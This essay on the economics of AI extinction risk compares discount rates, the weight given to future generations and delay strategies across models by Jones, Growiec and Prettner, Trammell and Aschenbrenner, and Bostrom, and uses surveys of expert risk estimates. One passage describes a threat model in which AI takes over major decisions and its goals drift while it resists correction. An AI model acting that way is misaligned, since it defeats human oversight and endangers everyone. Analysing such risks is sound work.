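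The wording of the British rule doesn't make clear whether it covers extinction. Extinction is completely irreversible, but it eliminates future generations rather than transferring wealth between generations. The 125-year limit also works against the rule's purpose. Even at a rate of zero, 125 years of a steady population contains only 3.1 times the life-years that living people have left, so no δ between zero and 0.5% can raise the multiplier above 3.1.

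Freeman and Groom would drop the second calculation. They think the Treasury should publish a single rate for each level of risk and each length of time, and that officials should address fairness between generations by reporting the undiscounted benefits year by year. For the $9,000 programme at a risk of 0.9%, that report would show about 300,000 American life-years saved in expectation in the year after the danger, and the same in every later year for as long as the population held steady. These figures would show a minister clearly what was at stake, but they wouldn't help her decide how many years of benefits to count.

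The reviewers don't think a standard rate works for effects more than 125 years away, or for projects large enough to change the economy's growth rate. For these, they recommend an explicit analysis of people's welfare, designed for the project in question. A programme against AI extinction meets the first condition, and possibly the second, so on their advice no official rate would settle its value. The officials doing the analysis would have to choose δ themselves. Freeman and Groom list only two plausible values for Britain, 0% and 0.5%. With a background extinction risk of 0.19% a year and the danger ten years off, the break-even is 0.07% if δ is 0% and 0.22% if δ is 0.5%.

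## What do economic models find when AI also speeds up growth?

Freeman and Groom recommend analysing people's welfare directly when judging very large projects, and a few economists have already done this for AI. In their models, an imaginary planner maximises discounted welfare over an endless future, and a single rate determines both how patient people are within their own lives and how much people not yet born count. Jones's 2025 paper kept these apart by adding the next generation as a separate term. In two of the models, AI can also make everyone much richer, so the planner has to weigh faster growth against a chance of extinction.

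### How much risk is faster growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), Jones asks how large a chance of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. In his model, AI raises consumption growth from 2% to 10% a year but may kill everyone on the day people start using it. Jones values a year of life at six times annual consumption and, after allowing for births and deaths, discounts the future at 2% a year.

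The answer depends mostly on η, the number in the Ramsey rule for how fast extra consumption loses value. The table gives the largest risk the planner would accept:

| η | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite wealth at once | Infinite wealth, discounting at 0.55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 91% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 0.9% |

If η is 1 or less, utility rises without limit as people get richer, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite wealth, which Jones finds unappealing. If η is above 1, utility has an upper limit. With an η of 2, a year of life is worth 6 units today and can never be worth more than 7. A planner who expected incomes to stay at today's level would therefore accept at most a 1/7, or 14%, risk of extinction in exchange for infinite wealth. Ordinary growth would deliver part of that gain anyway,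 which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

A commenter in the LessWrong thread *chad jones paper modeling ai and x risk vs growth* objected that this result is built in, since people who care little about enormously wonderful futures won't risk much to reach them. That objection is fair for wealth, but the ceiling applies to what one person gains from consumption in one year and doesn't limit the value of longer lives or more people. If AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk with 10% growth and an η of 2 would rise from 4.9% to 29%.

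Lower discounting then has the opposite effect. At the lowest rate Jones tries, the planner would accept a 3.1% risk for infinite wealth alone but a 91% risk for infinite wealth and a halved death rate. The birth rate in the model stays the same, so fewer deaths make the population grow half a percentage point faster for ever, and a patient planner who counts everyone values that very highly. The acceptable risk can be high even without endless population growth. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling life expectancy doubles the population, and Jones's planner would accept a risk of up to 50% for it.

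Counting future people more therefore favours caution if AI would only make them richer, but it can favour developing AI despite the risk if AI would let them live longer or increase their number. This difference matters if safety means giving up the technology, but not for a programme that only lowers the risk.

### Dangers that arrive late

The April 2026 version of *The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, extends the analysis to extinction that comes long after people have handed control to AI. It breaks the danger into four probabilities: that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, that it takes over the main decisions, that its goals are wrong from the start, and that goals that were right at first go wrong later and the system resists correction. If each is 50%, the total risk is 19%. In the model, consumption grows by 1.75% a year without a takeover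 and by 5% to 40% with one.

In the paper's central case, where η is 1.5, the discount rate is 3% and AI raises growth to 30%, the planner accepts at most a 0.28% risk of immediate extinction. (The paper gives 0.0028% in one place, but its table and discussion support 0.28%.) If extinction were certain, the planner would accept AI only if the end came at least 196 years later.

The discount rate moves the acceptable immediate risk in different directions depending on η:

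| Discount rate | η = 1 | η = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 88% | 0.08% |
| 1% | 69% | 0.22% |
| 3% | 45% | 0.28% |
| 5% | 34% | 0.28% |

Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient population accepts more immediate risk, but their figures support this only when η is 1 or less. In that case, patience raises the value of wealth that keeps growing. When η is above 1, utility is bounded, and ordinary growth also eventually brings people close to the limit, so patience mainly raises the value of what extinction would destroy.

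The very low figures for an η of 1.5 come largely from a choice of units. The paper's results fit a current level of consumption about 47,000 times subsistence, as if a person could live on roughly a dollar a year. With an η of 1, this makes a year of life worth 10.8 years of consumption, which is higher than Jones's 6 but reasonable. With an η of 1.5, it makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, or $24 million for an average American. With an η of 2, the figure is $2.6 billion. The health department uses about $611,000. Putting Jones's value of life into the same equations, with a 3% rate and 30% growth, changes the acceptable risk a great deal:

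| η | As published | With a year of life worth 6 years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

So the claim that a planner with realistic risk aversion would tolerate almost no risk depends on a value of life that no government uses. The broader finding, that tolerance for risk falls sharply once utility is bounded, still holds when that value is changed.

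### What the planner would pay every year

Growiec and Prettner also ask what share of consumption the planner would give up, every year for ever, to remove the risk entirely. They do this only for an η of 1. In one case, which they match to the AI researcher Yann LeCun's low estimate of the danger, there is a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of extinction 50 years later. The planner would pay at least 10% of consumption a year at every rate they try:

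| Growth with AI | Discounting at 0.2% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 23% | 15% | 12% |
| 10% | 70% | 30% | 17% | 13% |
| 30% | 96% | 52% | 25% | 18% |

This result depends less on the units. With Jones's value of life, the smallest payment falls from 12% to about 7.5%, and the 25% figure falls to about 20%.

The payments look less extreme next to the growth that comes with them. If consumption grows 30% a year, someone who gave up a quarter of theirs would be back at today's level within a year, and someone who gave up 96% would be back in under 11 years.

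It is tempting to read the table as showing that the payment rises because a patient planner cares more about the unborn. For a risk p of immediate extinction, and with g for growth and ρ for the discount rate, the model reduces to

**share paid = 1 − e^(−p × (10.8 + g/ρ))**

The 10.8 is the value of a year of life today, and g/ρ is the extra value that comes from growth. Without growth, the second term is zero and the discount rate drops out, so the planner would pay 10.2% a year to remove a 1% risk whether the rate was 0.2% or 5%. A lower rate gives later people more weight, but those people also make the payments, and the two effects cancel. With growth, a lower rate raises the payment to remove an immediate risk only because it gives more weight to the higher incomes of later centuries. It also gives more weight to the delayed risk, which hardly matters at a 5% rate.

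The planner in these calculations maximises average welfare, so a year counts the same whether 8 billion or 80 billion people are alive. A planner who also counts the number of people subtracts population growth from the rate, as in *The Paradox of Doom*, because a year with 1% more people counts for 1% more. With a 1% rate and population growth of 0.8% a year for ever, that planner would use the 0.2% column, and with 30% economic growth the payment would rise from 52% to 96%. Growiec and Prettner also allow for intermediate views, which subtract only part of the population growth.

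This adjustment is easy to overuse. If the world's population kept growing by 0.8% a year, it would reach about 25 trillion in a thousand years, but the UN expects population growth to end in the 2080s.

### Safety spending over time

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, let the planner change safety spending as the world gets richer. With the values they use in their simulation, the risk of extinction each year is

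**yearly risk = k × A × x²**

where A is the level of technology, x is the share of possible consumption that people keep, and k is a constant. Doubling technology doubles the risk, while giving up half of consumption cuts the risk by three quarters. The planner spends on safety up to the point where the last dollar's cost in welfare equals the reduction in risk times the value of the whole discounted future.

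In a poor world, extra consumption is worth a lot and the future is worth less, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the risk rises with technology. As people get richer, they value an extra dollar less and survival more, so the planner starts spending on safety and the risk falls. The simulation starts in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and assumes 2% growth, an η of 1.5 and a 2% discount rate. Safety spending starts about a century later.

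Their discussion of patience gives no simulation at lower rates, but we can solve the same equations again:

| Discount rate | Safety spending starts | Consumption given up in 2024 | Risk per year in 2024 | Chance of long-run survival from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (their choice) | about 2049 | none | 0.11% | 65% |
| 1% | about 2027 | none | 0.11% | 78% |
| 0.1% | 1949 | about 60% | 0.016% | 96% |

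At Stern's rate, the planner would already be giving up more than half of what people could consume. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose several of the numbers partly to make the illustration clear, so the exact dates and shares shouldn't be taken seriously. They also admit that it is unappealing for the planner to spend nothing on safety for so long. That happens because the first dollar of safety spending in the model isn't especially effective, and they say changing this would not affect the long run.

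In this model, if η is 1 or less, utility grows without limit as consumption rises, and the planner never cuts the yearly risk fast enough. Extinction is then certain in the long run, however low the discount rate. If η is above 1, utility is bounded and the risk falls fast enough to leave some chance of surviving indefinitely. The discount rate affects how large that chance is.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that a richer world and a more patient planner have similar effects on safety, though with their numbers patience has the larger effect. Once safety spending has begun, halving the discount rate cuts the yearly risk by roughly 43%, while doubling the level of technology cuts it by only roughly 13%, because better technology also brings new dangers.

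Jones treats the world without AI as safe from the risk under study, and so do Growiec and Prettner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) instead argue, in the abstract of the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, that if any risky technology already exists, stagnation isn't safe, and the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero. Their claim is about technology in general, so it doesn't settle whether a government should speed up AI.

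### A programme that ends after ten years

The $9,000 programme costs about $860 a head each year for a decade, whereas Growiec and Prettner's payments never end. Comparing their 10% of consumption with the programme's 1% of GDP therefore doesn't show that the programme is a bargain.

Suppose the $860 had to be paid every year forever to remove a tenth of a risk that we face now. If a year of life is worth $250,000 and the risk is p, the yearly benefit per person is 0.1 × p × $250,000, which equals $860 when p is 3.4%. Each generation pays for its own survival, so the answer is the same whether we count only the living or everyone who will ever be born, and the multiplier is effectively 1.

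If the payments stop after ten years, later generations get the benefit without paying, and that is why counting them lowers the break-even so much. The same contrast appears in Growiec and Prettner's model if we use an η of 1, ordinary growth of 1.75% and a cost of 1% of GDP, which is about 1.5% of consumption:

| Discount rate | Break-even, paid for ten years | Break-even, paid for ever |
|---|---|---|
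| 0.2% | 0.016% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 0.12% | 1.2% |
| 3% | 0.35% | 1.4% |
| 5% | 0.55% | 1.4% |

Lowering the discount rate from 5% to 0.2% divides the break-even by about 35 if payments last ten years, but doesn't quite halve it if they are permanent. The ten-year figures at 1% and 3% are lower than the running example's mainly because a year of life is worth more in this model. Anyone applying these models to a real programme therefore needs to know how long the payments last before worrying about the discount rate. If AI systems needed costly supervision indefinitely, counting future people would do much less to justify the cost.

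The models also provide little evidence on whether a safety programme would work. Growiec and Prettner calculate the most a planner would pay for complete safety, but not how much a given amount of spending would reduce the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume a relationship between spending and risk and support it with Shulman and Thornley's estimates, which rest on judgment. Jones leaves safety spending out of *The A.I. Dilemma*. He adds that it may be best to hold AI back until the risk can't be lowered any further, and only then apply his cut-offs. His model can't be used to choose that date, unlike a later model of AI timing by Bostrom.

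## Does the answer change if the safeguard is delay?

Governments could also reduce the risk by slowing AI down, so that researchers have longer to make it safe. The $9,000 programme costs money, but the main harm from a delay may be lost lives. If advanced AI would bring cures for diseases that kill people now, some people would die during the delay who could otherwise have been saved. A delay of a few years would make almost no difference to people born in 2200, but if AI caused extinction, they would never exist.

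### What a year of waiting costs

About 170,000 people die every day, a figure that Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts at the centre of his case against long delays. That comes to 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. Suppose that AI, if it went well, would let everyone alive at the time live for centuries. A person who dies the year before it arrives loses those centuries, and a catastrophe would take the same centuries from everybody. If only people alive today count, a year's delay is therefore worthwhile when it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points. Counting future people raises what a catastrophe would destroy but hardly changes what the wait costs:

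**cut in risk needed = share of people who die during the wait / multiplier**

A multiplier of 3 lowers the figure to 0.25 points. The money value of a life doesn't appear in the formula, because lives are at stake on both sides.

The calculation assumes that successful AI would quickly stop nearly all deaths, in poor countries as well as rich ones, and would give the old and ill as many extra years as the young. It leaves out other harms of waiting, such as lost income. It also slightly overstates the loss from deaths during the wait, because those people would have gained nothing if the launch had gone wrong. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, correcting for this lowers the 0.75 points to 0.6.

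The assumption about cures matters most. If AI added only 20 years to each life, someone who died during the wait would lose 20 years, while the average person would lose 60 in a catastrophe (the 40 they have left plus the 20). The wait would then be justified if it cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.25 percentage points, even if only living people counted. If AI brought no medical progress at all, waiting would cause no extra deaths.

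Whether a delay is worthwhile also depends on a person's own chance of dying. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has a 0.05% to 0.08% chance of dying this year, so for her own sake she should accept a year's delay that cuts the risk of AI catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. A man with a 5% chance of dying this year would need a cut of 5 percentage points. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the best delay.

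### What Bostrom's 97% does and doesn't mean

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The average person has about 40 years left. He supposes that superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give people an average of 1,400 more years. Launching now gives more expected years of life than never launching if the chance of survival times 1,400 years is more than 40 years, which is true for any risk below 97%. If AI would add only 20 years to the 40, launching now is better only if the risk is below 33%.

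The 97% is a limit for choosing between now and never. It doesn't show that a 97% risk, or even a 50% risk, is worth taking when people could wait for a safer launch. Bostrom studies that choice in a second model, in which safety work cuts the risk by a fixed percentage each year and everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year until the launch. The best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

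**(d₀ − d₁) / (d₀ + s)**

Here d₀ is the yearly death rate before AI, d₁ is the rate afterwards (0.07%), and s is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If safety work removes 1% of the risk each year, the limit is 69%. If it removes 10%, the limit is 19%, and if it removes half, 3.4%. The table gives the best delay for three starting risks:

| Risk removed each year | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 95% |
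|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 31 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

(The table has 31 years where the paper prints 14.3, because the paper's formula gives 31.) The wait is short when progress is fast, because the danger soon passes. When progress is very slow, waiting is often pointless because people die while the risk barely falls.

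These delays are short partly because the model's death rate is too high. A yearly chance of death of 2.5% gives people an average of 40 more years, as intended, but it also implies about 570,000 deaths a day instead of 170,000. Most people face little danger until they are old, so far fewer would die during a short wait than in the model. If we put the real rate of 0.75% into the same formula, the best delay for a 20% starting risk and 10% yearly progress rises from 8 months to 11 years. For a 50% starting risk, it rises from 9.4 years to 20. Both would be a few years shorter if we allowed for the rising death rate of today's population as it ages. The 97% doesn't change, because it depends only on the 40-year and 1,400-year figures.

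In later versions of the model, the pace of safety work varies. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once researchers can study a finished system. He therefore often finds that the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely.

He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as pushing the work to less careful countries or military projects, or becoming a permanent ban. Such effects would make a delay reduce risk by less, or even increase it. He says his analysis alone doesn't support any particular policy.

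### Why a discount rate can lengthen or shorten the wait

A higher rate of time preference weakens the case for spending on safety, but Bostrom finds that it can strengthen the case for delay if only people alive today count. Most of the years of life AI would add come decades from now, after people would otherwise have died, while a catastrophe would take away the next few years too. At a rate of 3%, a year of life 40 years away counts for only 30% of one today, but the next few years count for nearly their full value. In his formulas, the highest risk of catastrophe at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97% to 44% when the rate is 3%.

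The effect can reverse if AI also makes life better. With no change in quality, a year before the launch is as good as a year after it, so someone who waits gives up nothing soon. But if life after the launch is twice as good, waiting puts off an improvement, and an impatient person minds that. The table shows the best delay for a 50% starting risk and 10% progress a year:

| Yearly rate | AI only lengthens life | AI also makes life twice as good |
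|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 years | 9.2 years |
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

Doubling the quality of life isn't always enough to reverse the effect. With an 80% starting risk and 1% progress a year, the best delay still rises with the discount rate, from 22 years at 1.5% to 31 years at 5%. Waiting reduces the risk only slowly in that case, and at a high discount rate the distant benefits don't justify the remaining risk, even if life would be twice as good.

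If a planner discounts future generations as well as future years, the same rate has two opposing effects on the best delay. It makes the living more careful with their own lives, which lengthens the delay, but it also reduces the multiplier, which makes the planner less willing to wait for the sake of the unborn.

### Longer lives shrink the multiplier

The 0.25-point figure calculated above rests on inconsistent assumptions. The loss from waiting is based on AI letting people live for centuries, but the multiplier of 3 is based on ordinary lifespans, where a newborn counts for twice as much as the average living person. If everyone's yearly chance of dying stayed at that of a 20-year-old, a newborn and a 60-year-old could both expect to live another 1,400 years. Adding one generation the size of the present one would then give a multiplier of 2, and the cut in risk needed to justify a year's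 delay would be 0.38 points.

The change is larger with a cut-off at a century. If people alive today could expect to live 1,400 years, almost all of them would still be alive at the cut-off. In a population of constant size, they would account for about 96% of the life-years lived before then, instead of 40%.

| Who counts | Ordinary lifespans | 1,400-year lives, births continue at today's rate | 1,400-year lives, steady population |
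|---|---|---|---|
| All life-years lived in the next 100 years | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.04 |
| Whole lives of everyone born in the next 100 years | 3.5 | 2.25 | 1.07 |
| Everyone, discounted at 1% a year | 3.2 | 2.25 | 1.07 |

The last two columns differ because, if hardly anyone dies, the population can stay the same size only if hardly anyone is born. If births continued at today's rate, the population would more than double in a century. With the century cut-off and continuing births, a year's delay would have to cut the risk by 0.46 points.

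Someone who expects AI to extend life this far and looks only a century ahead therefore reaches nearly the same answer about delay whether or not they count future people. This is an odd result for anyone who chose that horizon so that it would include their grandchildren. The grandchildren count as much as before, but their grandparents would still be alive and so count for far more.

The same stake makes spending on safety more attractive. If a catastrophe would take 1,400 years from each living person instead of 40, a programme that costs money but causes no delay has a lower break-even probability, even if future people don't count. How much lower depends on what people would pay for the extra centuries, which can't be estimated from wage studies.

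### What people want for their children and for humanity

Some of Bostrom's readers object less to his arithmetic than to what he leaves out. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom points out that he cares about future generations, which an analysis restricted to people alive today doesn't count. He also thinks ordinary people would balk at even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand-year life. He cites no survey for this guess, but it fits Bostrom's own remark that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once.

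Bostrom allows for this reluctance by assuming that each extra year of life is worth a little less than the one before. With his typical setting, the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching falls from 97% to 93%, or to 35% if people also discount the future at 3%. Both figures are far above 1%, so if Haggstrom is right about ordinary people, the model still leaves out most of what they care about.

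In the comments under an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader suggested that the analysis might be missing people's desires for their children to have happy lives, for the world not to end, and perhaps to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch, but that people also love their parents, who would benefit from an earlier one. In the paper, he suggests that these two concerns roughly cancel out.

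This answer works for children who are already alive. It doesn't work for grandchildren not yet born, or for the wish that humanity should continue, since no matching concern for the old pulls the other way. Bostrom agreed that the wish for the world not to end needs a separate analysis, which he had put off and might never write. We can get a rough idea of its effect by adding a fixed value for humanity's survival to his timing model, one that a catastrophe would destroy and a delay would leave intact. With a 20% starting risk and 10% progress a year, the best delay becomes:

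| Value placed on later generations | With the model's 2.5% death rate | With the real 0.75% death rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 11 years |
| A tenth of the value of the living | 1.4 years | 12 years |
| The same as the value of the living | 7 years | 18 years |

A modest concern for humanity's survival roughly doubles the wait if we keep the model's death rate, but adds only about a year if we use the actual death rate. In this example, correcting the death rate matters more than deciding how much later generations count.

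If future generations count, it also matters whether a catastrophe would leave survivors. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model can stand for the expected share of people killed. A launch certain to kill 97% of people is then as bad for those alive today as one with a 97% chance of killing everyone. But the 3% who survived the first could have descendants, so anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should think the second is worse.

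Another commenter argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. This is a good objection to letting one generation's interests settle the matter, but Bostrom doesn't claim that they should. He wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, and that it might be one caucus in a "moral parliament", his earlier model for weighing rival moral theories. On that reading, the short delays follow from the person-affecting stance alone, before it is weighed against other theories.

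Haggstrom finds this kind of disclaimer inadequate. He thinks a researcher is responsible for which question he answers first, because policymakers may take a partial answer as advice. He also argues that nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that the paper never mentions consent. Replying to a similar complaint from a commenter, Bostrom said that a patient usually makes the final decision about surgery but can still use an analysis of the odds. That seems right, but the analogy is strained because patients choose for themselves, while whoever launches superintelligence chooses for everyone, including people who would refuse.

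### If everyone who might ever live counts

Bostrom counted all possible future people in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* and reached a very different conclusion. He summarizes the paper as showing that even very long delays to technology can in theory be best if they lower existential risk.

If the population is steady and each death makes room for a birth, someone who counts everyone equally sees no overall loss of life-years from deaths during the wait. The only loss from a year's delay is a year of the better world that AI would bring. If humanity can expect to last another million years, that is about a millionth of what extinction would destroy. A cut in risk of 0.0001 percentage points would justify waiting a year, and a cut of one percentage point would justify waiting 10,000 years. If humanity were certain to last a billion years, a cut of one percentage point would justify waiting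 10 million years.

Those enormous delays are worthwhile only if the wait itself is safe. Pandemics and nuclear war could end humanity in the meantime, and Bostrom now stresses that superintelligence might remove such dangers. Taking AI out of Ord's combined figure of 17% a century leaves about 8%, or 0.08 points a year, if we pessimistically treat every such catastrophe as extinction. That risk threatens all later generations too, so a larger multiplier doesn't reduce it:

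| Who counts | Cut in risk needed for a year's delay, if waiting is otherwise safe | If AI would also end the other risks |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today | 0.75 points | 0.83 points |
| One generation added, with 1,400-year lives | 0.38 points | 0.46 points |
| Everyone, with a million years to come | 0.0001 points | 0.08 points |

With the other risks included, a one-point cut justifies waiting about 12 years instead of 10,000. A 2021 model by D. Binder that Bostrom cites gives a similar rule: launch when the yearly proportional gain in safety falls to the yearly risk from everything else. The 0.08-point figure assumes that AI would end those other risks. If AI left them unchanged, they would be no reason to hurry, and if it made engineered pandemics easier, that would be a reason to wait.

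## When does the weight given to future people change the verdict?

The weight given to future people changes the verdict on the $9,000 programme only if the risk of an AI catastrophe over the decade is below 0.9% but above 0.9% divided by the multiplier. Above that range, the programme is worth its cost for people alive today, and counting anyone else only strengthens the case. Below it, the programme isn't worth its cost even with future people included. With a multiplier of 3, the range is 0.3% to 0.9%. With Stern's time preference, which gives a multiplier of 25.7, it starts at 0.035%.

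### Where current risk estimates fall

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers about the technology's future since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, covers the latest survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The 1,580 researchers gave a median chance of 10%, and a mean of 18.3%, that future AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 5% in 2023, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The commentator Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom* gives the latest quartiles as 1% and 25%.

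The question gives no time frame, so we assume the risk is spread evenly over a century. The median answer of 10% then comes to 1.05% per decade, just enough to justify the programme for living people alone. With a multiplier of 3, the weight on future people would change the verdict for researchers who answered between about 3% and 8.6%. At most a quarter of them gave answers in that range, since it lies between the lower quartile of 1% and the median.

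The risk may come sooner than an even spread over a century implies. The same researchers gave a 50% chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. If all the risk fell within 20 years, 10% would be about 5% per decade. But the 10% may include outcomes in which people lose power and survive. If only half of it is extinction, spread evenly over a century, the extinction risk is 0.5% per decade, and the multiplier matters again.

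*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that different wordings of expert surveys produce substantially different results. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers' median date for automating every occupation was 2098, 56 years later than their median date for machines that do every task better than humans. Only about one in ten invited researchers replied, and AI Impacts thinks its sample contains too few people from the leading AI companies.

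A newer set of forecasts comes with dates. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports what a panel of AI experts said in May and June 2026 about AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gave these chances:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

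In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or beats the best people at mental and physical work. If the risk grows steadily between the dates, the chance of catastrophe over the next ten years is about 0.36% in the slow scenario and 2.2% in the rapid one.

These figures include catastrophes that most people survive. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, forecasters answering *AI catastrophe to cause near extinction* (2019) gave a 45% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one happens, kills at least 95% of people, though their answers varied widely. Multiplying the figures by 45% gives a rough extinction-level risk of 0.16% per decade in the slow scenario and 1.0% in the rapid one.

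We can now ask how large a multiplier each estimate needs before the programme is worth its cost:

| Estimate | Risk per decade | Multiplier needed if the programme removes 10% of the risk | Multiplier needed if it removes 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, lower quartile | 0.10% | 9 | 90 |
| Researchers, median | 1.05% | none | 8.6 |
| Researchers, upper quartile | 2.8% | none | 3.2 |
| Expert panel, slow progress | 0.16% | 5.6 | 56 |
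| Expert panel, rapid progress | 1.0% | none | 9 |
| Jones's benchmark | 0.5% | 1.8 | 18 |

A multiplier of 3 changes the verdict only for Jones's benchmark, and only if the programme removes a tenth of the risk. But nobody knows which of the panel's scenarios will happen. At even odds, the extinction-level risk is about 0.6%, so the multiplier would matter. We should also count deaths in catastrophes that leave survivors, since these matter to living people too. If those catastrophes kill a third of humanity on average, the programme passes when the chance of rapid progress is above about 58% counting only living people, or above about 13% with a multiplier of 3. Many people would put the chance between those two figures, where the multiplier changes the verdict.

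The forecasts may also be too low for this purpose. The formula requires the risk without the programme, but some panel members expected early disasters to lead to protective laws before 10% of people died. So their forecasts already include some of the safety effort that the calculation is meant to evaluate.

Some widely reported figures can't go in the table. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity* reports that more than 270 experts assembled by the MIT AI Risk Initiative put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% if nobody adds safeguards. But they counted any harm above a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, and at $14.2 million a life, $100 billion is equivalent to about 7,000 deaths.

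Older exercises are mainly useful for showing how far apart people's estimates can be. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 participants discussed their disagreement at length. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%, or about 2.9% and 0.016% per decade. The concerned group could approve the programme without counting future people, while the skeptical group would need a multiplier of more than 50, so adding one generation wouldn't change either group's answer.

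### If the programme removes only 1% of the risk

If the programme removes a hundredth of the risk instead of a tenth, the range in which a multiplier of 3 matters becomes 3% to 9%.

Every estimate in the table is below 3% per decade. A multiplier of 3 is no longer enough to justify the programme, but a multiplier of 9, which corresponds to a time preference of about 0.3% a year, would be enough at the median researcher's estimate. By contrast, NDTV reports that the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton thinks there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, potentially within a decade. That risk would justify even this weak programme if we counted only living people.

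If the programme made AI safer permanently, as in the earlier case with Stern's numbers, we should compare the break-even with the whole 10% instead of one decade's share. The median researcher's estimate would then be slightly above the 9% break-even, though many people alive today would have died before the later dangers arrived. So how long the effect lasts can matter as much as a multiplier of 9.

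### What is known about what the money buys

The published estimates of effectiveness rest on judgment, so we can't use them to determine whether 10% or 1% is closer to the truth. Researchers can test whether a method makes a particular AI system behave better, but estimating how much it changes the chance of extinction requires assumptions about future systems, how companies use them and what rivals do.

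Current spending is also uncertain. Shulman and Thornley put spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI below $100 million a year. They cite Ord's estimate of $10 million to $50 million worldwide for 2020, which is too old to be a good guide to 2026. Even if spending is now $1 billion a year, the running example's $310 billion a year is 310 times as much.

At the smaller scale, the weight on future people hardly matters. The $10 billion that Shulman and Thornley would allow for AI over a decade is about $30 per American. If the risk is 1%, the money is well spent for living Americans as long as it removes at least 1 part in 3,300 of that risk. With a multiplier of 3, it needs to remove only 1 part in 10,000. Only someone who thinks safety work is almost useless would doubt that it can achieve the first reduction, and it is hard to imagine evidence that could tell the two reductions apart.

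Large budgets are harder to justify because the best opportunities are funded first. Shulman and Thornley give the example of engineered pandemics, with made-up numbers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratory research would halve the first chance and better monitoring would halve the second, so either alone removes 0.5 percentage points. Whichever is done second removes only 0.25 points, so its break-even is twice as high, and a multiplier of 2 would exactly offset this.

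### Would counting everyone demand too much?

Shulman and Thornley use this point to argue against basing government policy on longtermism. They think a government that treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss would have to impose sacrifices that voters would reject. It might pay scientists large salaries to leave slightly risky fields, or cut Social Security and medical care to fund underground colonies. They also think such a policy would gain little, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies the most useful work, and the remaining work would reduce risk much less.

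Whether it would gain little depends on how fast the returns fall. Suppose the risk is 1% and a government can buy the $9,000 programme repeatedly, each time for another 1% of GDP a year over the decade. It stops when the next round isn't worth its cost:

| | Each round removes half of the remaining risk | Each round removes a tenth of the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Only living people count | 3 rounds, 0.13% risk left | 2 rounds, 0.81% left |
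| Multiplier of 3 | 5 rounds, 0.03% left | 12 rounds, 0.28% left |
| Multiplier of 25,000 | 18 rounds, almost none left | 98 rounds, almost none left |

If each round halves the risk, Shulman and Thornley are right that the longtermist policy's extra sacrifice would achieve little. Counting only living people removes seven eighths of the risk for 3% of GDP, and the longtermist policy spends six times as much to remove the rest. If each round removes only a tenth of the risk, counting only living people leaves four fifths of it in place, and the longtermist policy would spend 98% of GDP for ten years. These sums ignore that each dollar is worth more to people as they get poorer, which would stop the spending much sooner. Shulman and Thornley's claim that voters would refuse the sacrifice is most convincing in this second case, where they are wrong that it would achieve little.

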